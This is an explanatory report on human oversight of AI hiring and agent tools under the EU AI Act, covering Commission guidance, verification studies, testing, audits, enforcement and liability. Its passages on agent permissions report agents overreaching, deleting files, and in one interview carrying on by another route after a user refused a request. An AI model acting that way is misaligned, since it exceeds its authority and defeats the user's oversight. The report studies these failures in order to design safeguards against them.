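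According to the European Commission, a recruitment chatbot can be high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision, though many employers will assume otherwise. Whether a system falls under a listed use depends on what it is for, and human involvement can't change that. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would make little sense for that oversight to exempt them from the requirement.

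Human involvement can matter indirectly because it may help a provider show that its system qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3), for instance because the system only prepares an assessment or improves work that a person has already finished. The Commission wants that exemption read narrowly, and its recruitment examples show the limits.

| What the system does | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
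| Organises information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt |
| Writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has set | Exempt |
| Works out for itself which qualifications the job needs | High-risk |
| Scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview | High-risk |
| Suggests improvements to a candidate's CV and shows them only to the candidate | Outside the listed uses |

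The Commission looks at an agent's whole chain of steps. Suppose the company sets up an agent that copies CVs into a table, compares them with the job advert, proposes a shortlist and books the interviews. Copying the CVs and booking the interviews would be exempt on their own. But because the chain influences who gets an interview, they are part of a single high-risk system, even if the company gives each step to a separate agent.

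The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission first accepted comments until 23 June. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) notes that it then extended the deadline to 23 July. The Commission has said it will adopt the final text by the end of 2026, according to a software vendor's blog post, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). Legal 500 still called the text a draft on 12 November, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The Commission plans separate guidelines on providers' and deployers' obligations, so for now employers must work out for themselves what competent oversight of a chatbot involves.

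### How workers check text, code and actions

The best-known figures on unchecked use come from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* reports that more than 32,000 of them were workers, of whom 58% intentionally used AI at work. Almost half admitted to using it inappropriately. The press release, carried in The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, reports that 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% make mistakes in their work because of AI.

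The 66% doesn't measure what share of AI output goes unchecked or what is at stake when people skip the check. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a synonym, for example, has no need to verify the answer. The 56% may well be too low, because people can report only the mistakes they noticed, and those who never check will notice few. The fieldwork began in November 2024, so the answers describe older tools.

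When workers check AI text, a glance at the references isn't enough, as the 2026 experiment with 46 physicians showed.

Much of the newer research on agents concerns people who write software. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of how developers work with coding agents, reports that only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did. It recommends that teams treat reviewing code and approving actions as separate checks. That seems right, because the finished code can be flawless even if the agent deleted a folder while writing it. An agent that produces a tidy table of applicants could have done the same.

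Users who approve an agent's actions one at a time catch some problems. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group saw prompts for 238 actions in which the agent overreached. They approved 96 of these (40%), so they caught about 60%. At that rate, a user whose agent overreaches three times in a session has about a one in five chance of stopping all three, assuming each catch is independent.

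Other participants wrote permission rules in advance, and these rules blocked less overreach than case-by-case approval did. In the first randomised sample of 94 people, the difference was 25 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 40), but its size is uncertain because only 16 of them wrote rules. An employer shouldn't assume that a worker can write good permission rules on her first day with an agent.

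Users may stop reviewing an agent's actions if it asks for approval too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves any code hidden in the script. A collection of reports can't show how common either problem is among all users.

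*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners decide on permissions, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the boundary. An employer therefore learns as little from a long list of approvals as from a low override rate. People may read requests less closely as the number grows, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* lists this only as a hypothesis for future research.

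### Whether the worker's task is hopeless

Specialists can't fully measure these systems either. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR stated in May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. A recruiter with a queue of applications can't be expected to determine how capable the strongest models are when specialists can't.

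But she doesn't need to, because METR's problem is with very long tasks, while hers take a person a few minutes and have answers that somebody can look up. Even a perfect figure from METR wouldn't settle her question, since a model may complete half of all day-long tasks and still misread one licence in 20. She can judge whether the assistant gives the right results on a task she knows. The AI Act also defines a system's intended purpose by its use and the context and conditions of that use, so classifying the system doesn't require judging everything the underlying model can do.

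Good results on cases with known answers are evidence about similar cases and little else. Such testing also fails for work that has no known answers, such as a reorganisation of the company's driver records that takes an agent days. The company then has to split the work into parts that somebody can check, or have people do it. A harder problem is that people turn to an assistant for things they can't do themselves. A recruiter who doesn't read Finnish can't tell whether the translation of a Finnish reference is right, however carefully she looks. Somebody who reads Finnish would have to supply the correct answers before she could test the assistant.

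### Testing an assistant on 30 past cases

Suppose the recruiter wants the assistant to copy facts from CVs into a table. The Commission's draft exempts software that does only this, and the task has clear right answers.

She first writes down a task she can test, such as "list every driving licence with its expiry date, and the start and end of every job", rather than "help with CVs", which can't be tested. She also decides what counts as an error, in this case any missing, invented or incorrect entry. She does this before seeing the results, because afterwards she would be tempted to forgive near misses.

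Then she collects 30 CVs from last year whose facts a colleague has already checked against the applicants' documents. She should draw them at random, because the ones she remembers are probably unusual. She removes the names and leaves out any CV she used while drafting the instruction, because the assistant will look better on those than it really is.

She gives the assistant each CV in a new conversation, with the instruction and settings she will use in her daily work, and compares its table with the known facts. She notes the date and, if the vendor reveals it, the model version. At five minutes per CV, the comparison takes two and a half hours.

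Say the assistant got 27 of 30 CVs right. In two of the others it swapped the day and month on a foreign licence, and in the third it missed a job listed in a sidebar. She can use these errors to set limits on the assistant's use. She enters foreign licences by hand, and nobody rejects an applicant for a career gap without checking the original CV. Two errors don't prove that the assistant is especially unreliable on foreign licences, but entering them by hand takes so little work that it's worth doing anyway.

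After each update she runs the same 30 cases again and adds about ten new ones. Using the same cases makes a change easier to see. If the assistant now gets six CVs wrong that it used to get right, and none has improved, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is about 1 in 32. Assistants can give different answers to the same question even without an update, so she should run the set twice at the start to learn how much the results normally vary. Because she may not hear about every update, it also makes sense to repeat the test every few months.

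### What 30 cases can and cannot show

A test of thirty cases will usually expose a bad assistant, but it can't prove that an assistant is good. The middle column below gives the chance that the test reveals at least one error. The last column gives the number of cases she would need to test, without finding an error, to claim with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below the figure in the first column.

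| True error rate | Chance that 30 cases reveal an error | Error-free cases needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.9% | 14 |
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 2% | 45% | 149 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |

Thirty correct results therefore suggest that the error rate is below about 10%. An assistant that gets 5% of CVs wrong would still get all 30 right about one time in five. If the recruiter then used it for 450 CVs a week, it would produce more than 20 faulty entries in that time. The result with three errors is also imprecise, since the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 26%.

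The test is less reliable for small groups within the sample. If only three of the 30 CVs contain a foreign licence and the assistant reads all three correctly, it could still misread 60% of such licences. A company that hires many drivers from abroad needs a separate set of 30 CVs from such drivers. Thirty CVs are also too few to detect the kind of unfairness that took 855 men and 855 women to find.

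Whether 30 cases are enough depends on what happens to an error afterwards. If the recruiter compares every licence date with the document before she hires anybody, a 5% error rate only takes up some of her time. If the company rejects applicants directly from the table, she shouldn't accept 5%, and the system is probably high-risk anyway. Seeded errors test whether she will spot the remaining errors, which a good result on the 30 cases doesn't show.

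### Testing an agent and limiting what it can do

The same procedure works for an agent if the company runs it on copies of its data. Suppose an agent updates the drivers' records when new certificates arrive. The analyst gives it 30 past batches of certificates, then compares the complete records before and after and checks any messages the agent tried to send. Checking only whether the new certificates are in the right place would miss a record that the agent changed or deleted without reason.

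Even after 30 clean runs, the agent could still do something harmful in nearly one run in ten. At 40 runs a week, that could mean almost four incidents a week. The company can accept this risk if it can undo the damage, for example by restoring yesterday's records, but not if the agent could send rejection letters to the wrong people.

Permissions should therefore depend on how much damage an action can do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests allowing low-risk actions, requiring approval for risky ones and prohibiting some, and *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes also considering whether an action can be reversed. At the logistics company, the agent could read certificates and prepare changes freely, but a person would approve each batch of changes from a list of old and new values. The agent's account would not have permission to delete records or send emails. The recruiter would then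 read one request per batch instead of dozens, and the block on deletion would still work on days when she approves everything without looking.

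## Checking that oversight works, and who answers when it fails

From December 2027, an inspector can ask the logistics company to show that the person overseeing its screening tool is competent. The works council, which employees elect to represent them, may also want to know this, as may an auditor the company hires. None of them can observe competence directly, so each has to decide what to accept as evidence.

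### Checklists and empirical tests

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum describe two ways to get that evidence. The first is a checklist based on Article 14. Their sample items include whether somebody has made the overseer aware that people tend to trust AI output too much, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether a stop button exists. The second is an empirical test, in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while the auditor records whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right decisions. They expect future audits to fall somewhere between the two.

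A checklist is quick and cheap, and it applies the same criteria to every company. It also reveals gross failures, such as a tool that offers no way to reverse a rejection, which fails no matter who oversees it. But the logistics company could satisfy all three sample items with a recruiter who catches one error in five. Langer, Lazar and Baum add that an employer can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. This is harder if the employer wrote down its target hit rate before the first test.

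A test measures what the auditor wants to know, but someone with experience in human studies has to plan it and interpret the results. Those results may not apply to another recruiter or to the next version of the tool, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test. Small firms would find this hardest. But an employer that already mixes seeded errors into daily work has most of the data and would mainly need the panel's time.

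An auditor can check some of Article 26(2)'s requirements using ordinary records, without running an experiment.

| Requirement in Article 26(2) | What a checklist can confirm | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | A signed assessment | Hit and false-alarm rates on cases that the auditor chose |
| Training | Attendance and course material | The team's results before and after the course |
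| Authority | A job description, an override button | The share of reversals that took effect, and how the company treated the people who made them |
| Support | A workload cap, a contact at the provider | Decisions per hour in the logs, and how often the reviewer opened the original application |

Proposals for auditing high-risk systems can rely heavily on checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into checks and sorts them into controls, such as documents and procedures, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. Five of its seven checks on technical robustness are tests, but none of the seven on human agency and oversight is. Three of those seven concern users' consent and preferences, which have little to do with catching errors. Another is a control that assesses whether operators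 can supervise the system and intervene, which seems hard to do without watching them try.

Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest adding an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result. Testing only in those cases would miss the worst case, in which the checklist gives a clear result that is wrong. An authority would do better to test a random sample of companies and any whose records look odd.

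### What organisations report about themselves

Many organisations already report having human oversight. *AI Governance for Safe Rural Automation* (Lawal, Koppel and Putans, 2026) reports a survey of people in 18 countries who knew how their organisations used AI in critical work, in fields such as energy, logistics and food processing. Of the 107 who answered the question on human oversight, 93 (86.9%) rated it 4 or 5 on a scale where 5 meant fully implemented.

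Lawal and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and the sample can't support a claim about organisations in general. They recruited participants through professional networks and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 127 people whose answers they kept, 70% were outside the EU, and 20 did not answer the question on oversight. If all 20 had given a low rating, the share would fall to 73%.

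A bigger problem, which even a perfect sample would not fix, is that somebody who gives oversight a 5 probably knows that the company has named an overseer and that an override button exists, but not how many errors the overseer catches. Suppose that 95% of organisations with effective oversight report that it is effective, and that 80% of those with ineffective oversight do too. If oversight worked in only 46% of organisations, 87% would still report that theirs was effective. A positive report would raise the chance that an organisation's oversight works from 46% to only about 50%. The 95% and 80% are invented, but the real rates may well be close together, since a manager rarely hears about errors that an overseer missed.

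Lawal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing work as people imagine it from work as they do it. Their questionnaire covers almost only work as imagined. It had no questions about who steps in when something abnormal happens, or whether past incidents had changed how people work. They suggest that organisations should have to trace a legal duty, step by step, to the screens, staffing and escalation routes that people actually use.

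### Following a decision through the company

An auditor could do this at the logistics company in a day or two. She draws a few rejected applications from the logs and finds out who reviewed each one, for how long, and whether that person opened the CV. With no manager in the room, she asks the recruiter to reverse a decision and stop the tool on a test copy. Then she picks some past reversals and checks whether those applicants got their interviews.

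The times in the log may be enough to show that a review wasn't genuine. If the recruiter confirmed 40 rejections in ten minutes, she spent an average of 15 seconds on each. Longer times are less conclusive, because a log can't show whether the reviewer did the thinking. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI had lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. A recruiter with a long queue could likewise ask a chatbot whether each rejection looks right.

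If the company presents results from its own seeded-error tests, the auditor should ask for the results of every test it ran. If a recruiter with a true hit rate of 80% takes the 14-error test five times and the company files only the best result, the chance that it files a perfect score rises from 4.4% to 20%. The auditor should also look at the seeded errors, because a company can raise the hit rate by choosing obvious ones. It is safest for her to pick the cases herself, from applications that the panel has re-read and the recruiter has never seen.

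Such an audit may be the first time an outsider looks at the oversight of a hiring tool. Article 43 lets the tool's provider carry out the conformity assessment itself, so no independent body has to examine the tool before sale.

### Official help in late 2026

Employers and inspectors cannot yet look up what the Commission considers competent oversight. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* gives two versions of the wording. The older one covers the requirements for high-risk systems, and the newer one adds the deployer's duties in Article 26.

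The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists eleven sets of guidance that the Commission planned to develop in 2026. Three directly concern oversight, covering the high-risk requirements, the obligations of providers and deployers, and how responsibility is divided along the chain from developer to user. None of these seems to have appeared by early December.

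The Commission's record suggests that employers shouldn't count on early guidance. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, the guidelines on classification were due on 2 February 2026, and even the draft came 15 weeks late. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that the guidelines on transparency were published in the Official Journal on 12 November, more than three months after the duties they explain began to apply. In the meantime, companies can put questions to the AI Act Service Desk, which the Commission runs alongside an online information platform.

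Enforcement is mostly a national matter. In Germany, the KI-MIG law took effect on 29 July 2026 and gave the main role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that also regulates energy and telecoms networks. According to PCtipp's *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt die KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* ("Federal Network Agency takes over AI supervision in Germany"), the agency supervises AI in sensitive areas, including certain systems for managing staff, and coordinates the other authorities. It is also the central complaints office, so a driver who suspects that nobody read his application can write to it. Its service desk offers a tool for a first estimate of a system's risk class and advice on building AI skills, aimed especially at small firms.

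BaFin, the German financial regulator, supervises AI that is directly connected with regulated financial business. In a statement that DATEV reproduces, BaFin says the Bundesnetzagentur remains responsible for AI used to manage a financial firm's own staff. A bank that scores borrowers with one tool and job applicants with another will therefore answer to two authorities, which would be a problem if they came to disagree about what makes an overseer competent. The Bundesnetzagentur's coordination centre is supposed to help with such questions.

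In Germany, it is clear who will enforce the rule on human oversight, but McClune's complaint that nobody has explained how to enforce it is fair. Inspectors also need time to use any method. In July, TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* (2026) called for staff and equipment for the agency. The association's members sell inspections and certificates, so it has an interest in strict rules, but an agency short of staff would probably fall back on checklists.

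### Whether to rely on overseers at all

Some critics think better audits would not solve the problem because requiring human oversight is itself a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his further charge that the policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm by pointing to the officials who review them.

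Green's first claim fits much of the evidence, including the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions and the professionals who did not correct for a discriminatory AI, but it goes too far as a general rule. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists worked well with AI after the organisers had carefully decided what each person would see and when. People can apparently oversee some systems under some conditions, which is a good reason to demand evidence for each oversight arrangement.

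The second claim, about what organisations would do without such policies, is harder to establish. Robodebt and the Polish profiling system are consistent with it, since both kept running while staff were formally in charge. But a government determined to save money might have used the same software with no reviewers. The AI Act also differs from the policies Green describes, because a high-risk system must meet requirements on data, accuracy and robustness even if a human reviews its output. If authorities enforce those requirements weakly, Green's worry applies fully to the Act, because the recruiter may then be the only safeguard.

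Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, also looks for the solution in how institutions work. He starts from the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, through lack of competence or bad incentives, and borrows a remedy from democratic theory. On this view, citizens can reasonably trust a government because its institutions are designed with distrust of officials in mind. Laux distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can influence a decision before it is made, from second-degree overseers, who check and correct decisions afterwards. He proposes six principles, mainly for public bodies. At the logistics company, they could take the following form:

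- *Justification*: the recruiter has to be able to give reasons for rejections she confirms as well as for those she reverses.
- *Periodical mandates*: her appointment as overseer ends after a year unless she passes a new test.
- *Collective decisions*: doubtful cases go to two or three people.
- *Limited competence of institutions*: whoever sets the hiring targets can't also judge whether the oversight is good enough.
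- *Justiciability and accountability*: a rejected applicant can contest the decision before somebody who did not make it.
- *Transparency*: the works council sees the results of the tests.

The second-degree overseer is also human and can make mistakes too, but her task is easier than the recruiter's because she can take her time over a small sample and need not see what the tool recommended. With the tool that gets 8% of its decisions wrong, if the recruiter catches half of the errors and wrongly reverses 10% of the correct decisions, about 4.6% of the decisions he confirms are wrong. If he confirms everything, 8% are. An overseer who re-reads 50 random confirmations a month should find about 28 wrong ones in a year in the first case and 48 in the second, which is enough to tell the two cases apart, though one month's sample is not.

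Distrust also has drawbacks. A small firm may not have enough people for a second layer of oversight, and a recruiter who feels constantly under suspicion may start choosing whatever is easiest to defend. Laux doesn't claim that his principles remove the risk.

Wilson and colleagues object to the phrase "human in the loop". They call its loose use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, because it makes a system sound safe even when people aren't told what the person in the loop sees, when she can intervene or whether her intervention makes any difference. They advise asking for evidence of the person's effect. Laux cites research suggesting that people initially trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is involved.

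Wilson and colleagues' legal argument is weaker under the AI Act than under the GDPR. Employers have an incentive to add a person to escape Article 22 of the GDPR, but adding one doesn't by itself exempt a tool from the AI Act's high-risk rules. Wilson and colleagues also don't count how often companies use the phrase "in the loop" as cover, and they propose surveys and fieldwork to find out what the people described this way do. An employer with no evidence of its overseer's effect may be deceiving the public or may never have thought to measure it, but the result for a rejected applicant is the same.

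Defenders of human oversight can answer that it is one safeguard among several. Article 14(2) supports them, since under it oversight deals in particular with risks that persist after the other requirements have been applied. How much protection the safeguards give together depends on whether they miss the same faults. Suppose the provider's tests find 90% of the tool's faults and the recruiter notices half of any that remain. If her chance of noticing a fault doesn't depend on whether the tests could find it, 5% get past both. But if she knows only what is in the manual, and the manual covers only what the provider tested, close to 10% may get through. An overseer adds most when she has her own source of information, such as the 200 applications that the company's panel re-read.

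Defenders also argue that only a person can hold authority over other people and answer for using it. BaFin's president, Mark Branson, makes this argument when he insists that people must still be able to correct and reverse decisions. Test results can't refute it because it doesn't claim that people are more accurate. The legislators seem to have accepted it. Laux recounts that the European Parliament wanted Article 14 to say that people should not interfere where this would increase the risks or harm performance, but the final text contains no such limit. Aircraft makers have disagreed on the same issue, and some build systems that can override the pilot.

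The argument from authority requires only that somebody can reverse a rejection, switch off the tool and explain herself to the applicant, which may be less than its defenders want. A recruiter doesn't have to confirm 2,000 decisions a week to meet that requirement, and a manager who hears every complaint and has the power to act could meet it better than a reviewer with 67 seconds per case.

### Who gets the blame

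When a wrong rejection comes to light, the log records the recruiter's name and the time of her click, but not who set her workload or decided what the screen would display. The provider can argue that its instructions called for human oversight, and the employer can argue that it appointed a trained person. Both arguments leave the recruiter with the blame, a position the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

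The Act places its duties on the provider and the deployer. Buscemi and colleagues summarise Article 14 as requiring that ultimate responsibility remain with human operators, but the article contains no such rule.

An investigator should therefore start with the conditions under which the recruiter worked.

| What the investigator finds | Who is at fault | Where the duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
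| The tool gives the recruiter no way to reverse a rejection | Provider | Article 14 |
| The provider knew that the tool handles career gaps badly and left this out of the manual | Provider | Article 13 |
| One recruiter has to check 2,000 decisions a week | Deployer | Article 26(2) |
| The company screens drivers with a tool meant for office jobs | Deployer | Article 26(1) |
| A trained recruiter with enough time misses one error | Nobody, unless it is part of a pattern | None |
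| The recruiter deliberately lets foreign applicants be rejected | The recruiter, and the employer towards the applicants | Employment and equality law |

The fifth finding will be common, because even a recruiter who catches 90% of errors, which is an excellent rate, misses one in ten. If her employer disciplines her for a miss, it is punishing her for a failure rate it accepted when it appointed her.

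A company can be the deployer even if it doesn't understand the software. The Commission's guidelines on transparency, as quoted by Jones Walker, treat whoever takes responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how it is used as the deployer, with or without technical control. A client that commissions an advertising agency, without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. By the same logic, if a recruitment agency chooses its own screening tool, the deployer is probably the agency and not the logistics company. If the logistics company tells the agency which tool to use and where to set the threshold, the company probably becomes a deployer.

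Fines go to the state, so they don't compensate the applicant. The Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025. Wilson and colleagues note that citizens' groups had already criticised it for leaving claimants with a heavy burden of proof. The EU's new product liability rules, for products sold after 9 December 2026, include software, but they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not a missed job. A rejected applicant's best claim is often under equality law, which forbids employers to discriminate in hiring whether or not they use a tool. That claim is against the employer, which then has to try to recover the money from the provider under their contract.

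### Protecting workers who override the system

McClune argues that organisations penalise people who override the system, though the Act relies on them to do so. The Act has no specific rule against this. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report infringements of the Act, so it would cover the recruiter if she told the Bundesnetzagentur that her employer had forbidden overrides. It wouldn't protect her for reversing a rejection, because that isn't a report.

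She has some indirect protection. Article 26(2) requires the employer to give her authority, and an employer that reprimands her for using it in good faith will struggle to show that she had any. A regulator could use that argument against the company, but it doesn't give her a claim of her own. Ordinary protection against dismissal may help, though how much depends on the country and the contract. An agency worker can lose an assignment without being formally dismissed.

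A works agreement can fill the gap. It could state that nobody suffers a disadvantage for overriding the tool in good faith or for stopping it, even if the tool turns out to have been right. This protection should cover lost shifts and poor appraisals as well as formal warnings. The works council can then compare the appraisals of recruiters who override often with those of recruiters who rarely do, if there are enough in each group.

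Seeded errors make this more delicate, because they test the recruiter as well as the oversight. Legal 500 notes that German works councils may have a right of co-determination over AI systems that can monitor employees' performance or behaviour. Software that records which errors each recruiter missed appears to fall clearly under that right even if it contains no AI, so a German employer should negotiate with the works council before it starts testing. A sensible compromise would let the recruiter and her trainer see her individual results, while managers and the works council see only the team's. The employer still needs to assess her individually to show that she is competent, so the agreement has to specify who does this and what happens if she falls short.

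### What workers and their representatives have a right to know

Under Article 26(7), an employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them at the workplace. Yusifli (2025), in *Labour Rights and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, considers this a marked improvement on the 2021 proposal, which contained no such duty. But workers often learn about a system only after the employer has decided to use it, and they have few ways to contest the system's decisions. According to Yusifli, the value of the information depends on national labour law and on whether the workforce has strong representatives. Both vary greatly between countries and companies.

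The duty requires the employer only to tell workers that they will be subject to the system. It doesn't require the employer to get their consent or to disclose how accurate the system is or how well its overseers perform. The duty covers the workers on whom the company uses the system, so the company has to tell drivers about a route planner that assigns work according to their records. The recruiter who oversees the screening tool is not subject to it in the same sense, unless the company also uses it to evaluate her. Job applicants from outside are not yet workers, but Article 26(11) separately requires the company to inform them.

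A works council that wants more has to rely on national law or negotiation. The most useful things to ask for are the tool's error rate on the company's own cases, the number of decisions per overseer per hour, the team's hit and false-alarm rates, and a list of the times somebody stopped the tool or tried to. None of these requires the company to reveal the provider's trade secrets or an applicant's identity. If the company can't supply them, nobody there knows whether the oversight works.
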